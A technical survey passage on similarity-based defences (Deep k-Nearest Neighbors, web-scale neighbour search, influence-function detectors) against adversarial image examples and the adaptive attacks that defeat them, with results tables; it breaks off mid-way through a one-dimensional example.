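# Prototype-based and nearest-neighbour defences against adversarial examples under adaptive attack

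## How similarity-based defences work and what it means for an attacker to know them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The standard illustration pairs a photograph of a panda, which an image classifier labels correctly, with an altered copy that people can't tell from the original but the classifier mislabels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced such images by searching for the pixel changes that most increased a network's prediction error. Barely visible changes were enough, and the same ones could also fool a second network trained on different data.

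Researchers have since proposed many defences, including a family that judges an input by its similarity to stored training examples, learned representatives of each class, summary statistics of a class, or earlier inputs. How well these defences work depends heavily on whether the attack takes them into account. An oblivious attack targets the undefended model, while an adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence to target all of it.

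### Small changes and how to measure them

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual definition, in which an altered input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most ε, the perturbation limit. For images, that distance is usually measured with one of two norms. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

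Results in one norm are weak evidence of robustness in the other. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a change of l2 length 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit of 0.5 that is common for the same dataset. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, researchers often allow l-infinity changes of a fifth or a quarter of the full pixel range, because the images are nearly black and white and a person can still read the digits after the change.

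*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why small changes to an image can fool a network. If a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. No single input moves by more than ε, but the total change grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea to a whole network by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moving each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

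Researchers use norm limits for convenience, and real attackers need not respect them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a model that isn't robust to small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly not be robust to more realistic threats either. Two measures of robustness under such a limit are common. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within ε. The minimum-norm perturbation is the smallest change that makes an attack succeed on a given input. Unless the attack is exact, both measures can overstate the defence's robustness, since a better attack can only lower them.

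Any new defence has to stand comparison with adversarial training, which Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, called the only empirical defence to have stood the test of time. The idea is to train the model on adversarial examples generated as training goes along. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

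min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L for its loss, y for the true label and δ for the perturbation. The inner part searches for the allowed change to each training image that most increases the loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. To solve the inner part, they used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient-sign steps and moves the image back inside the limit after each one. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest l-infinity-bounded attacks, in which the attacker knew the network's weights. Robust accuracy has since risen considerably. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles entries up to 2024 from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and the best CIFAR-10 model among them reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at l-infinity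 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. RobustBench uses a fixed suite of four attacks, which suits adversarially trained networks, but other kinds of defence need attacks designed for them.

### Four ways to use similarity

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier keeps the labelled training examples, finds the k closest to a new input, and returns the most common label among them. A nearest-prototype classifier stores only one or a few points per class and returns the class of the closest point. The simplest prototype is the average of a class's training examples.

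Both rules depend on what "closest" means, and pixel distance is a poor measure for photographs. A picture of a dog shifted sideways by a few pixels may be closer to a picture of a cat on the same lawn than to the original. So most modern versions measure distance in feature space. They pass each image x through a neural network and compare the activations φ(x) at some internal layer. A trained network tends to place images of the same kind of object near one another in feature space, even when their pixels differ.

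The most direct design built on this labels an input by a vote among its nearest stored examples. The network computes φ, and its final classification layer is either removed or used as a cross-check. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) runs the neighbour search at every layer of the network.

A detector based on distance or density keeps the ordinary classifier and adds a test. It scores each input using, for example, its distance from the average features of the predicted class, its mean distance to the nearest stored examples, or an estimate of how densely genuine examples fill the region around it. If the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the detector rejects the input without labelling it.

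A classifier with learned prototypes is trained with the nearest-prototype rule. Its prototypes are points in feature space, and training adjusts them along with the network's weights so that each image is close to a prototype of its own class and far from those of other classes.

The remaining design compares each query with earlier ones and treats close similarity as suspicious, whereas the other designs treat similarity as reassuring. An attacker who cannot see inside a model usually has to search for an adversarial example by sending long series of nearly identical images and watching how the outputs change. The operator of an online service can keep a compact record of each query and raise an alarm when a new one is too close to an earlier one.

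All four assume that an attack on an ordinary network will push an image over the border between two classes but not into the region where genuine examples of the wrong class lie, since crossing the border is enough to succeed. A panda image altered so that the network labels it a school bus should therefore still have pandas among its neighbours, lie in a sparse region of feature space, or lie far from every school-bus prototype. Papernot and McDaniel apply this reasoning to the network's layers. A misclassified image starts in the right class and ends in the wrong one, so its neighbours' labels should change at some layer, and the defence can detect that change. Defences that keep query records apply the same assumption to the attacker's whole search. They expect the intermediate images to stay close to the starting image, and hence to each other, unlike the images ordinary users send.

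### Feature distance as a target

However, this describes an attacker who was only trying to change the label, and an attacker can do more than that. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked that Euclidean distance between network features, then a popular proxy for how different two images look to a person, must be flawed if images that people cannot tell apart are classified differently.

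An attacker can also easily compute the gradients needed to attack such a defence. Suppose the attacker wants the features of x′ to match those of g, a stored example from the wrong class. The attacker then minimises ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖², whose gradient with respect to the pixels of x′ is 2J(x′)ᵀ(φ(x′) − φ(g)), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network, computes this gradient in one backward pass. A stored example that an attack steers towards or away from, such as g, is called a guide sample.

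A kNN classifier decides by counting its neighbours' labels, and this count has no useful gradient because a small change to the image usually leaves it unchanged. This can stop a standard gradient attack without removing the adversarial examples, an effect known as gradient masking. But the distances that determine which neighbours are counted are still smooth functions of the pixels, so an attacker can optimise them through a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the count.

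That feature steering works on real networks has been clear since Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, described what they called feature adversaries. They took a source image, picked a guide image from another class, and solved

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < δ

where x is the source, g the guide and δ the pixel limit. The objective contains no class label at all. With δ at 10 on the 255-step scale, they tried 100 random pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against a network called CaffeNet whose weights they had. CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's.

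A second measurement by Sabour and colleagues matters more for a neighbour vote. They looked up the three nearest neighbours of each altered image in CaffeNet's last hidden layer. In 71% of pairs, these were exactly the guide's three nearest neighbours, and in 95% at least two of the three were the same. Across six networks, the share of exact matches ranged from 71% to 91%. Checking density offers little more protection, because in two separate tests the altered images sat among the guide's neighbours much as natural images do.

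They also examined the older kind of attack, used by Szegedy and colleagues, which optimises only for a wrong label. The altered image did not end up close to its nearest neighbour in the wrong class, and a statistical model of that neighbourhood fitted it badly. The expectation behind similarity-based defences was therefore broadly right about oblivious attacks, but an attacker can change the objective so that it no longer holds.

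None of these networks had a defence, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to networks that do. The method was also less reliable on small images. With LeNet, an early digit-reading network, it worked for some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the datasets used in most experiments on similarity-based defences. For others, Sabour and colleagues had to loosen the pixel limit until traces of the guide became visible. The attack was also weaker in early layers. At δ = 10 it reduced the gap between source and guide to 12% of its original size in CaffeNet's last hidden layer, but only to 66% in the second convolutional layer, near the input. A defence that also checks early layers is therefore harder to defeat, though not obviously impossible.

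### What the attacker knows

White-box access means the attacker knows the model, its parameters and its stored data. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but that can still be enough for an attack. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) attacked networks this way by altering one randomly chosen pixel or a small set of them.

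Kerckhoffs' principle is a long-standing rule in security engineering that a system should stay secure even when everything about its workings is public except a replaceable secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to these defences and ask for evaluation against an attacker with full knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a less demanding minimum, an attacker who knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can send queries.

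Full knowledge of a similarity-based defence includes more than the network. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) attacks Papernot and McDaniel's design and assumes the attacker knows the network's parameters, the whole training set, the value of k, the distance measure, and the held-out examples that the defence uses to calibrate its confidence. Against a detector, the attacker would also know the class statistics and the rejection threshold.

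An attacker who has an ordinary network's weights does not need its training images, because the weights are enough to determine its output for any input. A kNN classifier has no weights of its own, so Sitawarin and Wagner treat the training set as their equivalent and give it to the attacker. When k = 1, for example, the border between two classes consists of points equally far from two stored examples with different labels, so removing one of those examples moves the border. An attacker who knows φ but not the stored examples is therefore missing part of the model. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) also gives the attacker the training data for plain kNN, along with the classifier's type and parameters.

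An operator might try to keep the stored examples secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by sending queries. Training images are hard to replace, since the defender would have to collect new data and perhaps retrain the network. An attacker can also still try to fool the system without them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe a limited-knowledge attacker who knows what kind of defence is in place, trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on the result transferring to the real system. Feature adversaries transfer imperfectly. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images that Sabour and colleagues had made for one network, but usually not as the guide's class.

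An adaptive attacker does not need white-box access. The natural attacker to consider for a defence that compares queries cannot see the model's weights, but may well know that the service keeps a record of queries, how it measures their similarity, and what threshold triggers an alarm. This attacker also knows part of the stored data exactly, because they sent it.

### What counts as a successful attack

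An attacker defeats a classifier by finding any x′ within the limit that the classifier mislabels. In a targeted attack, the classifier must give x′ one particular wrong label.

A detector can also reject an input, which changes the attacker's goal. Tramèr defines a detector as robust on an input x with true label y if it labels x correctly and, for every x′ within ε of x, either returns y or rejects x′. The attacker therefore needs an x′ within ε that the detector accepts and the classifier gets wrong.

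The attack has to pursue both aims together. Carlini and Wagner show one way to do this against a detector that was a second neural network. They merged the classifier and detector into a single function with an extra "adversarial" class, which scores highest whenever the detector would flag the input, and ran an ordinary targeted attack on it. On MNIST, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded every time, with an average l2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected network.

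The condition on x itself rules out a detector that rejects everything. In practice, the trade-off shows up in the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly rejects, and a detection rate means little without it. When Carlini and Wagner tested second-network detectors on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of oblivious attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

A neighbour vote can both label an input and reject it when too few neighbours agree with that label. The attacker then needs enough neighbours with the same wrong label to meet the threshold, and a bare majority no longer suffices. If the defence compares each query with a record of past queries, the attacker must find a working adversarial example before the alarms raised during the search lead the operator to cut off access.

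## What the defenders' own experiments showed

Researchers who propose a similarity-based defence usually first test it against existing attacks designed for ordinary networks, and some then create an attack tailored to the defence. Most defences did well against the existing attacks. Results against the tailored attacks varied more, and several of those attacks had weaknesses that make it hard to tell whether the defence worked or the attack was poor.

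### How Deep k-Nearest Neighbors reaches a decision

Papernot and McDaniel change how an ordinary trained network makes predictions without changing its weights. They run every training image through the network and store its activations at each layer λ along with its label. For a new image x, they compute the activations at each layer and find the k training images whose activations at that layer have the highest cosine similarity to those of x. The labels of those k images form a collection Ω_λ.

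The method then counts disagreements. For each possible label j, the nonconformity α is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ over λ of |{ i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j }|

This count means little alone, because some genuine images also have mixed neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel therefore compute the same count for a calibration set of genuine labelled images that the network did not train on, using each image's true label. If A is the collection of those counts, the score of label j is the share of calibration images whose neighbours disagreed at least as much:

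p_j(x) = |{ α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j) }| / |A|

The prediction is the label with the highest score. That score is the credibility, and one minus the second-highest score is the confidence. Low credibility means that the training data give little support even to the predicted label, while high confidence means only that they give little support to any other label.

Suppose the network has four layers, k is 75 and the calibration set has 750 images. Every input has 300 neighbours across the four layers. A clean image of a 3 has 280 neighbours labelled 3 and 20 labelled 8, so α is 20 for the label 3 and 280 for the label 8. If 300 calibration images have an α of 20 or more, the score of 3 is 300/750, or 0.40. If three have an α of 280 or more, the score of 8 is 3/750, or 0.004. The method predicts a 3 with 40% credibility and 99.6% confidence.

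An attacker now alters the image so that 140 neighbours are labelled 8, 130 are labelled 3 and the other 30 have various labels. The number of neighbours with a different label becomes 160 for 8 and 170 for 3. If 15 calibration images have counts of at least 160 and 12 have counts of at least 170, the scores are 0.020 for 8 and 0.016 for 3. The method predicts an 8 with 98.4% confidence, almost the same as before the attack, so only the low credibility of 2% reveals the attack.

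A defender who rejects inputs with low credibility has to choose a threshold, and the calibration step shows roughly how many genuine inputs that threshold could reject. Since genuine inputs resemble the calibration images, at most about 10% of them should have a credibility below 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 could reject up to about half of them.

### Results against oblivious attacks

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method with k = 75 on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes). Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, going from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN, and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

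They then attacked the underlying network with full access to its weights, but did not account for the neighbour search. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many smaller FGSM steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which looks for the smallest l2 change that changes the predicted label. The table gives the share of altered images that each system still labelled correctly, with l-infinity limits on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

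| Dataset | Attack | Limit | Network alone | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | no fixed limit | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | no fixed limit | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
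| GTSRB | CW | no fixed limit | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The CW attack, as the defenders set it up, stops just past the border between classes, so most of the image's neighbours still have the right label and the vote usually recovers it. BIM pushes the image further, and the method classifies fewer than one in five of these images correctly. It therefore fails as a classifier against an attack that wasn't designed to defeat it.

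Papernot and McDaniel relied instead on credibility, which was low for most of the wrong predictions. On GTSRB, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5, but a threshold of 0.5 could also reject up to half of genuine images.

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, tried a similar idea with far more stored images. They assumed that an adversarial change moves an image away from the set of images a physical process could produce, and tried to undo this by classifying similar genuine images in its place. Their system finds the 50 nearest images in feature space and averages the class probabilities that the network has already computed for them, giving more weight to neighbours whose probabilities are concentrated on one class. The stored images need no labels, so the database can be very large.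 The largest held 50 billion images from a social media site.

The experiments used ImageNet images altered by projected gradient descent, with the l2 length of the change limited to 6% of the image's length. The attack reduced the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 3.8%. The best version of the defence used a database of one billion images whose hashtags matched ImageNet classes, and reached 46.2% accuracy under attack and 68.1% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack was 58.7% when the attack images came from a smaller network, ResNet-18. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million training images as the database, accuracy dropped to 28.6% under attack and 47.1% on clean images.

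Dubey and colleagues call these settings "gray-box" and "black-box", but both attacks are oblivious, since neither accounts for the database search. The gain over simpler defences was also small. In their comparison, the web-scale search reached 46.2%, while a method that combines predictions over several crops of the image reached 45.6% in the same setting.

Another design, which Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) presented in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, leaves the classifier as it is and adds a detector. An influence function estimates how the network's loss on an input x would change if a training image z had counted slightly more during training:

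I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Both gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The detector uses this formula to find the training images that most helped the prediction on x and those that most harmed it, then measures how near they are to x in feature space. The helpful images tend to be among the nearest neighbours when x is genuine, but tend not to be when it is adversarial. A logistic regression, which is a simple two-class classifier, uses the distances and neighbour ranks to learn to separate genuine inputs from adversarial ones.

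Cohen and colleagues ran six oblivious attacks against a ResNet-34 network and reported their detector's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. Depending on the attack, the detector scored between 95.1% and almost 100% on CIFAR-10, between 96.2% and 100% on SVHN, and between 74.9% and almost 100% on CIFAR-100. Papernot and McDaniel had not turned their scores into a detector, so Cohen and colleagues built one, which scored between 85.2% and 96.9% on CIFAR-10.

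In these tests, the detector had trained on examples of the same attack used to test it. High scores under those conditions did not guarantee high scores against other attacks, even oblivious ones. When the detector trained only on FGSM examples, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.3% to 81.7% against projected gradient descent, and from 95.1% to 70.0% against EAD, an attack that favours changes with a small l1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). A version that used only the last hidden layer scored higher, at 93.9% and 87.0%.

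### Attacks the defenders designed themselves

Papernot and McDaniel assumed that their adaptive attacker, perhaps an insider, had the training set. They used the feature adversaries attack of Sabour and colleagues. For each test image, they found the image from another class with the closest activations in the first layer the defence checks. They then altered the test image to bring its activations in that layer closer to those of this guide image. They chose the first layer because the defence also looks for neighbours there and checks whether their labels agree with the final label.

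The attack changed the predicted class for 19.6% of MNIST inputs at an l-infinity limit of 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN inputs at a limit of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that, to a person, the successful images looked ambiguous or showed the digit that the method had predicted. They took this as a sign that an attacker has to change an image's meaning to beat the defence, and that limits on pixel changes are a poor measure of what people perceive.

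They are right about pixel limits. If a change within the limit really turns a 3 into an 8, the classifier is correct to call it an 8. But credibility is supposed to be low for ambiguous images, so the important figure is how many of the successful images would have passed a reasonable credibility threshold. A success rate based on the predicted label alone doesn't measure this.

The ambiguity may also have come from the attack. A network's first layer keeps most of an image's detail, so matching a guide there means nearly reproducing it. Sabour and colleagues had found it much easier to match a guide in later layers with changes that people could barely see. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors adds up disagreements over all layers, so an attacker might do better by matching fewer neighbours in the first layer and more in later ones. The attack also aimed at a single guide, although the defence uses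 75 neighbours in every layer. A more flexible attack might therefore have succeeded more often, or with less visible changes.

Dubey and colleagues wrote two attacks on their own defence. One adds the network's loss on the image's 50 nearest neighbours to the usual loss on the image, and the other works on the feature distances between the image and those neighbours. They gave the attacker the network, the feature function and the same one-billion-image database. Although each attack ran for only ten steps, they concluded that the defence breaks when the attacker has full knowledge.

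Dubey and colleagues then gave the attacker a different database from the defender's. With 500 million images in each, the defence remained effective when the databases overlapped only slightly, but accuracy fell quickly as the overlap grew. They argued that a real attacker would struggle to collect the same hundreds of millions of images, though they acknowledged that this is security by obfuscation.

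An attacker may not need those images. Both of the defenders' attacks begin by searching the attacker's own database for neighbours, so they get weaker as that database diverges from the defender's. In the undefended networks that Sabour and colleagues studied, an image steered towards a single guide image usually ended up with the guide's own neighbours. Neither of the defenders' attacks tried this, but an attacker with the feature function could use any image of the wrong class as the guide and expect the defender's database to return images similar to it.

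The attack by Cohen and colleagues has a more basic problem. Their attacker knows how the detector works and has the training set, but not the parameters of the logistic regression, so this falls short of white-box access. They modified the CW attack to solve

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + D(x′))

where ℓ rewards a wrong label, c balances the terms, and D is the total feature distance from x′ to the training images that were most helpful for the original image x. The detector, however, finds the most helpful images afresh for x′, using the label that the network now gives it. Once the attack has flipped the label, those images will probably support the wrong class, while D holds x′ near images that supported the right one. The two parts of the objective then pull in opposite directions.

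Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that D was a compromise, made because they saw no feasible way to differentiate through the neighbour search. The usual workaround is a surrogate loss.

Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy fell from 92.0% against the ordinary CW attack to 90.8% against the modified one. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 85.4% to 91.2%, so the attack meant to evade the detector was easier to detect. On SVHN, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 75.2%, but the modified attack flipped only 46% of the labels before the detector was applied, compared with 96% for the original. Cohen and colleagues suggested that only the images hardest to detect were left, and concluded that the detector is robust in a white-box setting. The results give that conclusion little support, because accuracy fell by almost 20 points on one of three datasets under an attack that works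 against itself.

Nobody appears to have published an independent attack on this detector, so its robustness to a well-designed attack is unknown. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) still lists it among state-of-the-art detectors, alongside Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and a method based on local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The computation it requires may have deterred researchers. Each new input requires an influence calculation for every training image, and Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of their 49,000 training images at test time.

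### A neighbour vote at a single layer

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, proposed a simpler design and tested it with an adaptive attack from the start. They replaced the network's final classification layer with a vote among the 75 nearest training images at one hidden layer. Their attack, adapted from one they had developed against Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, moves an image's features towards a group of stored images from another class.

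The defenders reported the mean size of the smallest perturbations that the attack found. Their main results were a mean l2 norm of 3.07 on MNIST, where an earlier defence had 2.3, and a mean of 2.30 on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table below gives this mean, followed by the accuracy on clean images.

| Dataset | Features | Ordinary output layer | Neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | raw pixels | – | 3.14 (94.6%) |
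| MNIST | ordinary network | 1.47 (98.8%) | 2.11 (98.7%) |
| MNIST | autoencoder | – | 3.07 (95.1%) |
| MNIST | l2 adversarial training | 2.91 (94.7%) | 3.04 (97.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary network | 0.21 (93.0%) | 0.14 (93.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 adversarial training | 1.24 (80.5%) | 2.30 (79.5%) |

The 3.07 on MNIST comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input without using labels. A vote on raw pixels did slightly better, at 3.14, so the autoencoder's only benefit was half a percentage point of clean accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner report losing 1.7 points of clean accuracy relative to the earlier defence. That figure matches the adversarially trained network, whose mean was 3.04, but the autoencoder's accuracy is 3.9 points below the earlier defence's 99.0%.

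On CIFAR-10, replacing an ordinary network's output layer with a vote made the model slightly easier to fool. Doing the same to an adversarially trained network almost doubled the mean adversarial perturbation, from 1.24 to 2.30, and lowered clean accuracy by one point. With perturbations limited to 0.5, robust accuracy rose more modestly, from 68.5% to 74.5%.

The two columns also come from different attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner used the CW attack on networks with an ordinary output layer and their own attack on the neighbour vote. They acknowledged that their own attack probably did not find the smallest perturbations, so some of the apparent gain may come from a weaker attack.

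On MNIST, a network with l-infinity adversarial training and a neighbour vote looked very robust to the defenders' gradient attack. The boundary attack, which uses only the predicted labels, not gradients, found much smaller perturbations, averaging about 2.0. It was so slow that they ran it on just the first 100 test images. They attributed the difference between the attacks to gradient masking. The boundary attack did no better than the gradient attack on the autoencoder, and about equally well on the network with l2 adversarial training, which makes the MNIST results for those two models more believable.

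### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Tests against oblivious attacks, which make no effort to evade the defence, can rule a defence out. Carlini and Wagner found that many published detectors missed adversarial examples from such attacks. A defence that passes has met only a minimum standard, because an attacker who knows about it will switch to a different attack.

A successful adaptive attack is informative because it produces an input that fools the defence. A failed attack is less informative, because the result looks the same whether no such input exists within the perturbation limit or the search missed it. Defenders are poorly placed to tell which is true, because they may build the attack on the same assumptions about adversarial examples that inspired the defence, and they have little reason to keep improving the attack once it has failed.

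Attacks on detectors can also fail for technical reasons. Many attacks, including the one Cohen and colleagues used, minimise the sum of a classifier loss and a detector loss. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) instead took each step on only one of the two losses, adjusting the gradients so that progress on one would interfere less with the other. This reduced four state-of-the-art detection defences to 0% accuracy, and the detectors flagged none of the adversarial examples.

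Tramèr offers a way to judge claims about a detector without attacking it. He proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although the classifier would be far too slow for practical use. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at l-infinity 8/255 would thus imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, although none of the papers had claimed such a classifier.

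## Attacks that optimise against the nearest-neighbour vote

When Papernot and McDaniel attacked their own defence, they steered each image towards a single guide sample in the network's first layer. In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the nearest-neighbour vote directly, which left the defence with much lower accuracy. They improved the attack a year later, and the results led them to withdraw the claims they had made for a defence of their own.

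### Giving the vote a gradient

A stored example x_i votes on an input x′ if it lies within a distance η of x′, where η is the distance from x′ to its k-th nearest neighbour. The vote jumps from 0 to 1 when x_i enters the neighbourhood and is constant otherwise, so the vote count has no useful gradient.

The mean attack is crude and needs no gradients. It finds the wrong class whose average training image is closest to x and moves x in a straight line towards that average until the label changes. Sitawarin and Wagner also tried moving x towards individual stored examples, and claimed that this finds the smallest possible change for k = 1, which is not true in general. *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the nearest point on the border may lie off all of these lines. The border between two stored examples a and b is the plane halfway between them, and the shortest route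 from x to that plane runs parallel to the line from a to b. Moving x towards b follows this route only if x lies on the line through a and b.

Their main attack replaces the jump with a smooth step. It selects m guide samples and solves

minimise Σ over i of w_i · σ(‖x_i − x′‖ − η) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−αt)) is the sigmoid function and α sets how steep the step is. The weight w_i is 1 if the guide sample belongs to the class the attacker wants and −1 if it belongs to the original class. A term with weight 1 is close to 0 when its guide sample is well inside the radius η and close to 1 when it is well outside. The sum therefore roughly counts the guide samples that do not yet have a vote. Its slope is steepest near η, so the optimisation concentrates on votes that are about to change.

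In their experiments, Sitawarin and Wagner chose the guide samples once, at the start, all from one wrong class. They also set η in advance to the average distance from a training example to its k-th neighbour, because recomputing it would have required a new neighbour search at every step.

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors holds a vote at several layers of a network, so the attack adds up the same loss over the layers:

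minimise Σ over λ, Σ over i of w_i · σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x′)‖ − η_λ)

f_λ(x) stands for the activations at layer λ, and each layer has its own radius η_λ. The altered image does not have to resemble any one stored image, and it can lose the vote in one layer if it wins by enough in the others.

### Results on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the defence for MNIST with Papernot and McDaniel's settings, including k = 75, and attacked 9,250 test images. The table compares their attack with the mean attack and with Papernot and McDaniel's original adaptive attack. The last two columns are averages over the images that fooled the defence, except in the first row. The l-infinity limit is on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

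| Attack | Limit | Accuracy | Mean l2 change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – | 0.664 |
| Mean attack | none | 13.13% | 4.408 | 0.017 |
| Original adaptive attack | l-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.660 | 0.081 |
| Original adaptive attack | l2 penalty | 16.02% | 3.459 | 0.019 |
| Original adaptive attack | l2 of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.435 | 0.139 |
| Sigmoid attack | l-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.476 | 0.104 |
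| Sigmoid attack | l2 penalty | 0.00% | 2.164 | 0.048 |
| Sigmoid attack | l2 of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.375 | 0.376 |

At an l-infinity limit of 0.2, the original attack left accuracy at 88.91%, while the sigmoid attack reduced it to 17.44%. At 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. With a penalty on l2 size instead of a fixed limit, the sigmoid attack fooled the defence on every image, with a mean change of 2.164.

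The comparison at 0.2 makes the sigmoid attack look like a bigger advance than it was, because the original adaptive attack was weak and badly designed. In Papernot and McDaniel's own tests, the original attack used knowledge of the defence and had a larger pixel limit, but still did much worse than the BIM attack, which ignored the defence.

An example from Sitawarin and Wagner shows why the first layer was a poor target. They altered a picture of a 6 so that the defence read it as a 5. Most of its nearest neighbours in the first layer were still 6s, but almost all of those in the last layer were 5s. The attack changed the result of the total vote across layers without changing the majority in the first layer, the only one the original attack targeted.

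Some of the l2 changes altered the digit itself. The attack closed the tops of a few 4s, which made them look like 9s, and in one case it removed part of the stroke that separates a 6 from a 5. The l-infinity changes were spread over the whole image and did not noticeably change the digit.

Credibility was supposed to catch such images, and most of them did score below 0.1. But rejecting everything below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, which is very low for MNIST, and 28% of the adversarial examples made at limit 0.2 still passed. At 0.3, 43% passed. Since the defence mislabelled every image at that limit, the attacker got past both the vote and the threshold on about 43% of the test set. The attack did not try to raise credibility, but when allowed to change the image more, it still raised the mean to 0.376 (last row of the table).

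A plain kNN classifier on raw pixels looked much harder to fool. With k = 75, the l2 version of the attack reduced its accuracy to 9.89%, but this took a mean change of 6.565, which was visible in most of the altered digits. At l-infinity 0.2, accuracy was still 85.14%. In *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, the slides for a workshop talk on the attack, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) concluded that both kinds of classifier seemed more robust than others "out of the box", but their next attack largely undermined that conclusion.

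### How a fixed radius overstates robustness

A one-dimensional example shows the weakness of the 2019 attack. Suppose the stored examples lie on a line, with class A at −1, 0 and 1 and class B at 3, 4 and 5. The input is at 0 and k is 3. The input's three nearest neighbours all belong to class A, and the furthest is 1 away, so η starts at 1.

When the input moves right to 2, the points 1 and 3 are both at distance 1, and the points 0 and 4 are both at distance 2. Just past 2, the three nearest points are 3, 1 and 4, and class B wins by two votes to one. The smallest change that flips the vote is therefore just over 2.

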